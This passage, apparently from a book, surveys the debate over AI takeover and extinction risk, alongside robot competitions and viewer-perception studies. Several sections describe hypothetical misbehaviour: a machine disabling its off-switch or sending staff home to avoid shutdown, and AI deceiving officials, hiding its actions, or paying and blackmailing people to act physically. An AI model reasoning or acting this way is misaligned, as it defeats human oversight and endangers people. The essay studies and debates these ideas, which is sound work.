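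Two claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) support the example. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If this is true, greater intelligence alone will not make a machine kind, as Moravec had hoped it would. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, machines with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources, continuing to exist and protecting their final goals from change.

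The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead, which gives it a reason to protect its own existence. In an invented example, a machine scores 100 points for finishing its task, has a 10 per cent chance of being switched off first, and loses one point if it disables the switch. It can expect 90 points if it leaves the switch alone and 99 if it disables it. A program that picks the higher number will disable the switch whatever its task is, without any fear of death.

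Russell had explained in 2014 why goals go wrong so easily. If a score leaves out something people care about, a program that maximises the score will often push that thing to an extreme. Suppose a program divides 100 units of electricity between making goods and filtering a factory's waste, and its score counts only the goods. Every unit used for filtering lowers the score, so the highest-scoring plan uses none. Greater ability makes the result worse when the goal is bad, because a more capable program will find this plan, while a weak one might miss it and leave the filters running.

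Most of this comes from Wiener. The paperclip factory is his bottle factory with a much more intelligent manager, and Russell quoted Wiener's 1960 remark about making sure that a machine's purpose is the one people really desire. But instrumental convergence gives a reason why a machine would resist its owner, which Wiener's comparison with slaves did not. Unlike Warwick's machine, this one doesn't need a separate goal of self-preservation, because it has to keep running to finish most tasks.

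Bostrom's argument also requires more assumptions than Wiener's did. Wiener's factory only had to act faster than its owner, while Bostrom's machine must be able to outwit everyone who tries to stop it. Orthogonality shows at most that a superintelligence with a terrible goal is possible, not that engineers are likely to build one. Engineers also train modern neural networks on examples and rewards rather than writing their goals in code, so a network might learn decent human aims, or aims that resemble them only in the situations its trainers checked. Rogerr's pursuit of the sun was a small example of the second outcome, although its builders had programmed it rather than trained it.

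Russell proposed that machines should be unsure what people want and should learn it from them. He and three colleagues worked out one consequence in "The Off-Switch Game" (2017). Suppose a machine estimates a 60 per cent chance that its plan is worth 10 points to its owner and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Acting without asking is worth 6 − 8 = −2 points on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine waits, and the owner blocks the plan whenever it is bad, the average is 6. The machine therefore does best by letting the owner switch it off.

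The result depends on how many bad plans the owner spots. If the owner spots half, the average falls to 2, and if the owner spots none, it is −2 again. Wiener described an owner who cannot follow a fast machine in time, and Russell's remedy does not give that owner any more time, although it removes the machine's reason to resist.

### The case for not worrying

Winfield objected in 2014 that this was a long chain of suppositions: people build an AI equal to a human, it fully understands how it works, it makes itself superintelligent, it starts consuming resources, and people fail to shut it down. He thought the risk improbable, though not impossible. If each step has a probability of one half given the ones before it, the probability of the whole chain is about 3 per cent; if each has a probability of one tenth, it is one in 100,000.

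This is useful because a vivid story can make every step seem likely. However, Winfield had no better way than Bostrom of finding the right numbers, and a 3 per cent chance of extinction would be alarming. Some of the steps may also be unnecessary. For example, people could design a superintelligent machine without waiting for a machine to understand its own workings.

Winfield (2014), in *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, compared the worry to fretting about the misuse of faster-than-light travel while neglecting climate change and bioterrorism. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because known physics appears to forbid faster-than-light travel, while human brains show that matter can be intelligent. His practical proposals were more convincing, and someone who feared the superintelligent machine Bostrom described would want most of them too. By 2017 he was calling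 out-of-control superintelligence a fantasy fit for the pub, but he also wanted safety standards, an accident investigation branch for driverless cars, and a rule that it should always be possible to find out why an AI made a decision.

Andrew Ng, a former member of the AAAI panel and by then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, made the best-known joke on the subject in 2015. He said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He meant that it was too early, since nobody has landed on Mars yet and people who tried to solve its housing problems now would probably waste their effort. In 1972 McCarthy had also said it was too early to speculate about takeover.

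Russell replied that AI companies were already trying to build human-level machines, so a better comparison would be a project to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. The disagreement is largely about lead times. If a safeguard takes 20 years to develop and the machine is 30 years away, researchers can wait 10 years before starting. But if they wait and the machine arrives after 15 years, the safeguard will be 15 years late. Ng's advice works only if researchers can predict the machine's arrival fairly accurately, and past predictions have been poor, some too early and others too late.

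Ng remained sceptical. In October 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify.

Other sceptics thought the warning confused intelligence with ambition. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who had built robots without central plans, told people to relax because researchers were very far from building machines with intentions of their own, good or bad. That is a fair answer to fears of a machine like the Terminator, which intends to harm people, but the machine Bostrom described could be dangerous simply by being good at carrying out an instruction.

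Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, the owner of Facebook, answered Bostrom and Russell more directly. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, and that engineers need not build it into machines. When Russell raised his example of a robot told to fetch coffee in an online debate that year, LeCun replied that designers would have to be extraordinarily stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

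In the example of the switch, the designers could subtract 50 points for disabling it. The machine would then leave the switch alone, because doing so would score 90 and disabling it would score 49. But if the machine could persuade the staff to go home, losing one point, it would score 99 again unless the designers had thought of that too. Wiener had made the same criticism of failsafe devices. LeCun's best answer is that engineers do not have to foresee everything at once. They made aircraft safe by building them, watching them fail and correcting the faults, and they could do the same with AI as long as the early failures were small.

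LeCun also thought there was plenty of time. In May 2024, after a leading safety researcher resigned from OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, he wrote that researchers needed at least a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat before urgently working out how to control AI much smarter than people. A cat can plan a jump, remember where it saw a mouse and cope with an unfamiliar room. Chatbots learned mainly from text, and LeCun believed this would never give them a cat's understanding of the physical world.

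This is a much better version of the old objection about clumsy robots, because LeCun offered a reason for the failures rather than relying on any one demonstration. It still assumes that a single scale runs from cats to people and beyond, but in 2023 ChatGPT could write a computer program, which no cat can do. If a machine can be far below a cat at some things and far above it at others, its danger depends on which abilities the harm requires, and LeCun's comparison does not settle which ones those are. He kept his view of chatbots, and at the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company that would build systems with a model of the physical world.

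### Twenty-two words

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war, and it did not mention robots. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, said he had not listed remedies because that would have diluted the message.

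The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun for their work on neural networks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described Hinton and Bengio as the two most cited computer scientists. The heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, also signed, as did Russell and his co-author Peter Norvig. Neither LeCun nor any of Meta's leaders signed.

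Some signatures on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* matter more because of what the signatories had thought before. At least five of the 25 members of the AAAI panel signed, including both chairs, Horvitz and Selman, who in 2009 had reported scepticism about losing control. Kurzweil, whose optimism had frightened Joy, also signed. Hinton had left Google that month so that he could speak freely. He told The New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but that he no longer thought so.

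Most of the jokes about Warwick would not have worked against these people. Nobody could say that Hinton and Bengio were outsiders to AI or had published too little, since the chatbots used their methods. If they were wrong, it was not because they didn't understand how the machines worked.

The number of signatures is weaker evidence than the names, since only people who agree with a petition sign it. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in January 2024 is more informative. The median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The figure is rough, because only about 15 per cent of the people they contacted replied and nobody can calculate such a probability. But it fits Hendrycks's remark to Roose that many researchers had worried in private, and it makes it hard to attribute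 the fear to a few eccentrics.

Critics turned from ridiculing the warnings to suspecting the motives behind them. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, a collection of comments by ten British academics, Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute called such claims a way of distracting attention from the decisions of large technology companies. Martyn Thomas of Gresham College, who took the danger seriously, still advised people to watch for companies seeking rules that would hamper their competitors. The suspicion is reasonable about executives who were racing to build the technology they warned about, but it does not explain why professors with nothing to sell signed the same statement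 or why Hinton gave up his job.

Aitken also said that AI systems are computer programs that "do what they are programmed to do", which is nearly what Samuel told Wiener in 1960. This argument is even less reassuring for neural networks than it was for Samuel's checkers program. Tony Cohn of the University of Leeds was more careful. He thought it was a strong safeguard that people set a machine's goals, but added that somebody might give it a dangerous goal by accident.

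The best criticism came from Nello Cristianini of the University of Bath, who pointed out that the statement did not describe any way AI could kill eight billion people. He said that if the signatories had a specific path in mind, they should explain it. Oscar Mendez Maldonado, a roboticist at the University of Surrey, read the 22-word statement as a warning about people misusing AI rather than about machines taking over, though its wording fits either reading.

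## Robots that fall, robots that outrun people, and how viewers respond, 2015 to 2026

Many people kept judging warnings about AI by looking at robots long after most of those warnings had come to concern software. In the New York Times article *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, Markoff (2015) quoted the businessman Elon Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates of Microsoft on the threat from AI. Musk had guessed that AI was the biggest threat to human existence, and Hawking had said that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. None of the three mentioned robots in the remarks he quoted. Markoff responded by pointing to a robot contest due the following month, which he thought would show that nobody needed to worry about a Terminator any time soon.

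The contest was the final of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which DARPA (the US defence research agency, formerly ARPA) held in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015.

### Eight tasks in an hour

DARPA wanted robots that could work in disasters too dangerous for people. Each robot had an hour to drive a vehicle to a building, get out, go through a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a power tool, carry out a surprise task, cross rubble or debris, and climb stairs. Markoff thought a person would probably need less than ten minutes.

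According to Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA's Robotics Challenge* (2015), people in a garage on the other side of the fairground made all the high-level decisions for the robots. To push the teams towards more independent robots, DARPA restricted the connection once a robot had opened the door. The operators then had a link of 9,600 bits a second, plus one-second bursts of fast data up to 30 seconds apart. On the slow link, a one-megabyte photograph would take about 14 minutes to arrive. Operators therefore waited for a burst, studied the picture, told the robot where to put its hand, and waited again. When a robot stood still for half a minute, it was often because an operator was deciding what it should do next.

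Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks, and the winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds. Robohub counted 19 teams that scored at least one point and ten that scored more than half the possible points. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* described the machines as "almost universally unimpressive". That was a fair description of what the audience saw, but the robots had improved a good deal in 18 months. In Pomona they worked without the tethers that had caught them when they fell at the December 2013 trials, and people steered them much less closely.

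### Why the robots fell

Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, compared the teams' accounts with the videos. They had competed as a joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University, so they knew the machines well but also had a reason to defend their field. They found no robot that had fallen because it moved too fast. The biggest problem was operator error, and each of the top six teams had a major one that led to a fall, a long delay, a failed task or a rescue by hand.

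Other failures came from small differences between the laboratory and the course. A Japanese team's robot misjudged the height of the ground by four centimetres and fell. KAIST had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Three of the best teams had software faults that they had not found despite extensive testing. Several teams used Atlas, a humanoid robot made by the American company Boston Dynamics that was 1.88 metres tall and weighed about 170 kilograms. Atkeson's team found that some part of its Atlas broke every few hours, or every few days at best.

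Nearly all the robots also failed to use nearby supports to stay upright, which Atkeson and colleagues wrote "even drunk people are smart enough" to do. No robot held the stair rail or put a hand on the wall while crossing the rubble.

Their own robot was the only one that attempted every task on both days without falling or needing a physical rescue. In *No Falls, No Resets* they credit a program that predicted falls. It continually calculated where the robot would have to put its weight in order to come to rest:

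stopping point = position + speed × √(height ÷ gravity) + push × height ÷ weight.

Here the position, speed and height are those of the robot's centre of mass, and the push is any outside force on it. Suppose the centre of mass is one metre above the ground and moving forward at 30 centimetres a second. The square root is about 0.32 seconds, so the stopping point is nearly 10 centimetres ahead. Then the robot catches on a door frame, which pushes it forward with 80 newtons, about the weight of an eight-kilogram bag. For a 170-kilogram robot, this moves the stopping point almost 5 centimetres further. If the robot's toes reach only 13 centimetres ahead of its centre of mass, the stopping point is now beyond them, and the robot will topple unless something changes.

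When the stopping point came too close to the edge of the feet, the program froze the robot and let the operators decide what to do. On the second day, the robot's forearm failed while the robot was cutting the wall. The drill jammed and pushed the robot backwards, the program froze the robot, and the operators recovered it.

This is a practical answer to Wiener's worry that operators may find out too late what a fast machine is doing. It works because a robot with both feet on the ground can safely do nothing for a while, unlike a robot in mid-stride or a missile defence system with a few minutes to respond.

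### What commentators made of the falls

IEEE Spectrum's compilation of the falls had 1.4 million views in its first month. DARPA's own compilation had 140,000. HuffPost took the malfunctioning robots as a sign that "maybe we don't have too much to fear". Hamacher (2015), in *We're not doomed*, reported the technology site Engadget's conclusion that the robot apocalypse had not arrived. Gizmodo set the falls to comic music in *How far are we from Terminator's killing robots?* and joked that robots would kill everybody eventually, but not for a long time.

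Most of these writers were claiming only that killer robots were not close, and they were right in 2015, when a robot could need a team of engineers to get it out of a car. But they would have needed a different argument against Musk and Hawking, because an AI can run on a computer without a robot body. Markoff's article contained better evidence than the falls about how soon AI might become dangerous. Gill Pratt, who ran the contest for DARPA, told him that machine perception seemed to have made extraordinary progress in five years, while planning and real independence had made little.

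Hackaday (2015) also joked that readers were safe from the Terminator for at least a couple of years, but then warned them not to be smug. In DARPA's first race for driverless vehicles, in 2004, no vehicle got further than about seven miles along a 150-mile course. Five vehicles finished the next year, so the failures of 2004 were a poor guide to how quickly the technology would improve.

The quick improvement in driverless cars did not guarantee that humanoid robots would improve as quickly, however. Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning team in 2005, told Markoff that his team had a relatively easy task and that the humanoid teams were "doing the hard stuff". Even after that win, it took well over a decade before the public could hail a driverless taxi.

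Robots that fell could still be dangerous. Atkeson's team could not touch its Atlas without rubber gloves and two emergency stops because of the risk of a 480-volt shock, though the team noted that it could safely poke the robot with a stick.

### Videos of robots at their best

Some Boston Dynamics videos had the opposite effect on viewers. One released in November 2017 showed a newer Atlas jumping between boxes and doing a backflip. Musk wrote on Twitter that this was nothing, and that within a few years the robot would move so fast that people would need a strobe light to see it.

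A video like this shows that a robot has done a trick at least once. It usually leaves out how often the robot failed, how carefully the engineers arranged the boxes, and what a person was telling it to do. Suppose a robot lands a backflip once in 20 attempts. If the engineers film 40 attempts, they have about an 87 per cent chance of recording at least one success, and viewers who see only a success may assume the robot lands it every time. Boston Dynamics was more honest than it had to be and ended its backflip video with a failed landing.

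Atkeson and colleagues made the same criticism of their whole field. They wrote that roboticists had produced many convincing videos, but that most robots, including older and well-tried designs, performed badly when somebody else controlled the test. A team from MIT had released a video of its Atlas balancing on one foot while people shook the vehicle it was standing in. On the first day of the finals, mistakes by the team's operators damaged the robot, which also hurt its performance on the second day.

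A compilation of falls is just as selective. The 23 teams at Pomona each had up to two runs of as much as an hour, and editors cut the footage down to a few minutes in which nearly every robot falls. Viewers can't tell from either kind of video how often the robots succeed. Atkeson and colleagues thought DARPA and IEEE Spectrum should have included some successes in their compilations and explained why the robots fell.

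### Faster than any runner

Races are better evidence because every robot runs the same timed course and the organisers can repeat the race a year later.

In April 2025, 21 robots started a half-marathon in Beijing and six finished. The fastest took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. According to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026), most of the robots could hardly move without remote control, and operators guided them all the way round. The next race, on 19 April 2026, had more than 100 teams. Lightning (translated as Flash in some reports), a robot made by the Chinese company Honor, steered itself round the course in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The human record, which Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set in Lisbon the month before, was 57 minutes and 20 seconds. Rogerr, the Reading robot that hit a kerb, had failed at the much easier task of following a man.

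Mint (2026) reports that another Honor robot, under remote control, finished before Lightning, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds. The rules multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, which raised its time to about 57 minutes and 59 seconds, so Lightning won. About 40 per cent of the robots ran autonomously.

The "autonomous" robots in the race still had human help. The rules let people intervene in four kinds of situation, and staff followed in vehicles to change batteries that had run low or overheated. The quickest teams could change a battery in under ten seconds without restarting the robot. One robot fell at the line, and another hit a barrier.

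In August 2026 robots beat human sprint records at the second World Humanoid Robot Games, also held in Beijing, with 2,056 robots from 16 countries. A robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026). Lightning took 8.94 seconds.

| Race | Best robot time | Robot's average speed | Human record | Record holder's average speed |
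|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-marathon, April 2025 | 2:40:42 | 2.2 m/s | 57:20 (set in 2026) | 6.1 m/s |
| Half-marathon, April 2026, autonomous | 50:26 | 7.0 m/s | 57:20 | 6.1 m/s |
| Half-marathon, April 2026, remote-controlled | 48:19 | 7.3 m/s | 57:20 | 6.1 m/s |
| 400 metres, August 2026 | 38.15 s | 10.5 m/s | 43.03 s | 9.3 m/s |
| 100 metres, August 2026 | 8.86 s | 11.3 m/s | 9.58 s | 10.4 m/s |

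China Today and Global Times reported the robots' failures, although both are Chinese state publications with good reason to sound enthusiastic. The district that hosts the half-marathon also uses it to promote its robot industry. Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) reports that on the opening day of the games a robot ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt, then lost its balance and crashed hard into the buffer wall. Only speed up to the finishing line counts in a sprint, so the engineers may have put less work into stopping.

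Robots also still fell in less demanding settings. In November 2025 the Russian humanoid AIdol walked onto a stage in Moscow for its public debut and fell on its face within seconds.

Even so, the joke about clumsy robots was much less apt by 2026, at least for running. In 2015 a robot took most of an hour to do eight tasks that a person could do in ten minutes. By 2026 robots could outrun people, and their limited battery life was the only reason left for viewers to feel safe from being caught.

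### Why hands lag behind legs

Running improved quickly, partly because robots can practise in simulation. Engineers build a simulated robot, let a neural network control its motors, and reward the network when the robot moves forward without falling or wasting energy. The small robots at Reading learned to avoid walls by similar trial and error, but had to practise on a real floor. Nikita Rudin and colleagues reported in 2021 that about 4,000 simulated four-legged robots, practising at once on a single graphics processor, had learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about 20. The trained network then worked on a real robot.

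No simulation matches the world exactly, so engineers vary the simulated conditions. They might make the floor sticky in one attempt and slippery in the next, or change the robot's weight. A network that can control the robot across the whole range has a good chance of working on a real pavement with conditions within that range.

Simulated falls also do not damage the robot. At the rehearsal for the 2015 finals, Atkeson's team and one other missed a chance to learn by skipping most of the tasks. They skipped them because they could not use safety ropes, and Atkeson's team believed that a fall would wreck its Atlas.

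Better hardware helped too. In 2015 the motors in the forearms of Atkeson's Atlas overheated and shut down. China Today attributes the greater speed of the 2026 robots to stronger motors, more flexible joints and better cooling. Some teams used liquid cooling to lower the temperature of the main joints from 70 or 80 degrees Celsius to about 60.

Handling objects is harder to rehearse than running because a hand can touch an object in many more ways. A running robot has its left foot, its right foot, both or neither on the ground, which makes four cases. A robot hand with five three-part fingers and a palm has 16 surfaces, each of which may or may not be touching an object, which makes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations. Each combination changes how forces pass between the hand and the object. Most of them never matter, but a robot turning a key in its fingers goes through several in a second. This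 is also why the robots at Pomona did not use the stair rail. As Atkeson and colleagues explain, more contacts make a task mechanically easier but complicate the planning.

Engineers know a great deal about a racecourse before the start, but a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen may also have to find out whether a bag is heavy, whether a glass is wet or how far a sponge will squash. People learn these things largely by touch. In 2015 Atkeson and colleagues called for sensitive skin over a robot's whole body, partly so that it could tell its own mistakes from outside pushes.

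Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who had told people in 2014 to relax about AI, based a case against humanoid robots on this difficulty in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Several companies hoped that neural networks would learn to use robot hands by watching videos of people at work. Brooks objected that such videos leave out what the hands feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of the most sensitive kind. He cited experiments in which people with numbed fingertips had great trouble picking up and lighting a match.

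His strongest point is that engineers trained chatbots on an enormous amount of text, but nobody has a comparable amount of data on what hands feel. A video of someone tying a shoelace, for example, does not record how hard the fingers press.

The numbed fingertips are weaker evidence. They show that people who have relied on touch all their lives do badly when they suddenly lose it, but a machine that has never had touch might learn to do more with its cameras. There is some evidence that it can. In December 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence showed robots with cameras and simple grippers, rather than human-like hands, washing a greasy pan, making a peanut butter sandwich and using a key. Other companies have accepted part of Brooks's argument and put touch sensors in their robots' fingertips.

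However, Physical Intelligence had trained its robots on each of those tasks, and a household robot would also have to handle tasks it had not been trained on. Longer jobs are also difficult. In a 2025 contest called the BEHAVIOR Challenge, programs controlled a simulated robot through 50 long household tasks, and the winning entry scored about 26 per cent, including credit for tasks it only partly completed. That result was about a year old by December 2026, which is a long time in a field where the best robot half-marathon time fell by more than two thirds over the same length of time.

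Sales are a less direct sign of what robots can do. China Today reports that Chinese firms shipped 14,400 humanoid robots in 2025. It adds that one company, Galaxea AI, had filled thousands of orders for robots to carry, grasp, place and package objects, and planned to make them by the ten thousand in 2026. These orders show that customers want to try such robots, but not how often the robots drop things. Nor do they show whether the robots could do the same work in a stranger's house, because a factory can arrange its shelves and boxes to suit a machine.

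In his essay, Brooks also described falls, which viewers had found funny and reassuring in 2015, as one of the main reasons to keep full-sized walking robots away from people. He advised staying at least three metres away, because such a robot uses a lot of energy to stay upright and can hurt anyone nearby when it fails.

### Experiments on viewers

The crowd at Pomona groaned in sympathy when a robot fell and cheered when one turned a valve. This amazed Pratt, since a robot was only metal, wire and software. "I don't cheer for my laptop," he said. Psychologists have tested people's responses to robots more carefully, though seldom with human survival in mind.

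Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, showed 311 Americans a four-minute film, made to look like a documentary, that included an interview with a robot. Some saw Geminoid HI-2, an android with hair, skin and clothes that copies its engineer's appearance. Others saw NAO, a small plastic humanoid that is clearly a machine. Some viewers heard that the new generation of robots could outperform people at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving, while the rest heard only that the robots could do these things. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how much robots in general threatened human jobs, resources and safety.

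| Robot in the film | Viewers told that robots outperform people | Viewers given no comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Android (Geminoid HI-2) | 4.88 | 4.33 |
| Humanoid (NAO) | 4.25 | 4.49 |

Superior ability significantly raised the feeling of threat only when the robot also looked human. Among people told that robots were superior, those who saw the android gave ratings 0.63 points higher, about half a standard deviation. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had seen the android would give the higher rating about 64 times in 100. The combination of appearance and ability explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in the ratings, so the viewers' other opinions and experiences mattered far more than the film.

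Viewers of the superior android also saw a greater threat to human identity and uniqueness than viewers of the superior humanoid, with scores of 4.56 and 3.65. They were less willing to support robotics research as well, scoring 5.12 against 5.85 on a ten-point scale.

An earlier test on 85 other people suggests that a film can easily mislead viewers about a robot's abilities. They watched only the interview, in which the robot described its own abilities, and rated how well it could lift heavy objects and play sports. NAO is less than 60 centimetres tall and Geminoid cannot stand up, but both scored about 5.7 out of 7, apparently because the viewers believed what the robots said.

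Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, studied obedience instead of ability. Americans watched a video of robots doing various tasks and learned either that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, or that they could only follow commands. Those who learned that the robots could disregard commands rated robots in general as more threatening, viewed them more negatively and were more opposed to robotics research. Obedience is closer to the argument about takeover, since Warwick and Bostrom both warned about machines that resist their owners. But the result is not surprising, because people who have just heard that robots can ignore orders have good reason to find robots more threatening. The experiment also does not show whether they would have believed that robots can ignore orders without the film.

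It does suggest that viewers at Pomona may have drawn the wrong lesson. If people fear robots mainly when they think nobody controls them, the fact that operators were making the decisions was more relevant to that fear than the falls.

People can like a robot more when it makes mistakes. Manuel Giuliani and his colleagues had 45 people, most of them university students, talk to a NAO robot and build things from Lego on its instructions. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. It worked perfectly for 24 people and made eight mistakes for the other 21, such as repeating a word as if stuck or telling the person to throw three bricks on the floor. The robot also asked why some people are afraid of robots, and in the faulty version it interrupted the answer after two and a half seconds. According to *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots*, a report of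 a workshop where Giuliani spoke, people liked the faulty robot significantly better and did not rate it as significantly less intelligent.

With groups this small, only a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more would normally count as significant, so a study that finds a significant difference may well overstate its size. *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* cites other research finding that people put less trust in the reliability of a robot that has made mistakes. The two results are compatible, since people can like a robot and still doubt its reliability.

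In 2014 Robinette and colleagues simulated a robot that guided people out of a dangerous building. After the robot made a mistake, people thought significantly worse of it, but this did not affect whether they followed it the next time. If this holds more widely, people who laugh at a machine's failures may still let it make decisions for them, which is how Wiener expected trouble to start.

For *I saw it on YouTube*, Dennis Küster and colleagues showed 160 people popular online videos of Boston Dynamics robots and of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Their results suggest that an unexpectedly human-like ability may do more than a human-like appearance to make viewers think a robot has a mind. This does not quite contradict the experiment with the android, because seeing a mind in a machine is different from feeling threatened by it. The results also suggest that a backflip might impress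 people in a way that a narrator's claim about weightlifting does not.

None of these experiments measured what people believe about human survival. The closest statement in Yogeeswaran and colleagues' study was that robots "pose a direct threat to human safety and wellbeing" in the long run. They averaged the answers to it with answers to other statements, including one about job losses, so a viewer who worried mainly about work could still score high. They also measured viewers' responses just after the film, so it is unknown whether the effect lasted until the next day.

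To find out whether falling robots make people dismiss the danger, researchers could show one group the falls from Pomona, another the Beijing sprint and a third no robots. They could then ask each group how likely machines are to take over by 2100, and ask the same question separately about machines without bodies. If the falls lowered both answers equally, viewers would be judging software by how well robots stay upright. A short video probably has a small effect. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups, the researchers would need about 400 people in each, more than Yogeeswaran and colleagues had in their whole experiment.

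## Whether AI could endanger humanity without capable robots

Sceptics of the newer warnings asked how software could kill everyone, and then keep itself running, without the physical means to do either. Their opponents answered that the software could get those means from people, or wait until people had built them.

Whether AI could endanger humanity without capable robots depends largely on the kind of disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction, in which everyone dies, from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people may live in comfort but lose for good any real influence over the future. Permanent disempowerment is roughly what Warwick and Butler had in mind. The paper also argues that each step towards a disaster needs its own evidence. A devastating cyberattack, for example, would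 show that AI can do great damage, but not that it could hunt down the last survivors.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, were sceptical about the danger. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They tried to disprove it, examining only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

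The team examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet. An AI might cause a nuclear war if a government gave it a part in the decision, if it fooled officials with false messages or technical data, or if it broke into the control systems. But the world has a little over 12,000 warheads, so to kill all 8.2 billion people directly, each warhead would have to kill nearly 700,000 on average, and much of humanity lives in places far too thinly populated for that. The team also considered fallout and the cold that would follow the fires, and concluded that some people would most likely survive.

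Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thought a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. It would have to kill about 99.99994 per cent to leave only 5,000 alive. Isolated communities would cut off contact with outsiders, so the AI would also have to go after them. The team could neither show that this was a likely route to extinction nor rule it out.

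Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could leave no habitable place on Earth. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length, the researchers called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They found it unclear what AI would contribute. The study therefore came closer to refuting its own hypothesis than one would expect from the magazine's subtitle, which said extinction "wouldn't be that easy".

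In every scenario the AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control over physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

The requirement that an AI must aim to kill people is the most doubtful, since Bostrom's paperclip machine would kill them without that aim. Vermeer answered that none of his scenarios could happen by accident, which is convincing for the three he studied. But his team did not study a machine industry that gradually took over the land, water and air that people need.

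An AI that killed the people who maintain it would need robots able to run mines, power stations and chip factories, which is much harder than running a half-marathon. Without repairs, a computer centre that lost 10 per cent of its machines each year would have 35 per cent left after ten years and about 4 per cent after thirty. In practice it would stop much sooner, because power stations need fuel and crews.

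*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, records one speaker whose case rests on the expectation that superintelligence will arrive before machines can sustain themselves. If such a machine wrecked civilisation, he argues, it would fail too, and some people would outlive it. This is a good argument against an early extinction, but it does not rule out the collapse of civilisation. It also assumes that the machine would act before it could sustain itself, though a machine clever enough to wreck civilisation would presumably know that it depended on civilisation for electricity.

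### How software could act through people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everybody, think that lacking a body would hardly hinder it. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that crime bosses have run their empires from prison. They argue that an AI with Internet access can do whatever a person working from home can. It can pay people, trick them, blackmail them or just ask. They mention that hundreds of people turned up for a Halloween parade that did not exist, because of something an AI had written. They also mention that when OpenAI withdrew a chatbot that flattered its users, many of them demanded it back, although it had never tried to recruit them.

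Software can therefore be dangerous even if it cannot move anything itself. Warwick underestimated his own example of a network limited to banking and trade, since whoever controls the banks can hire people to do physical work.

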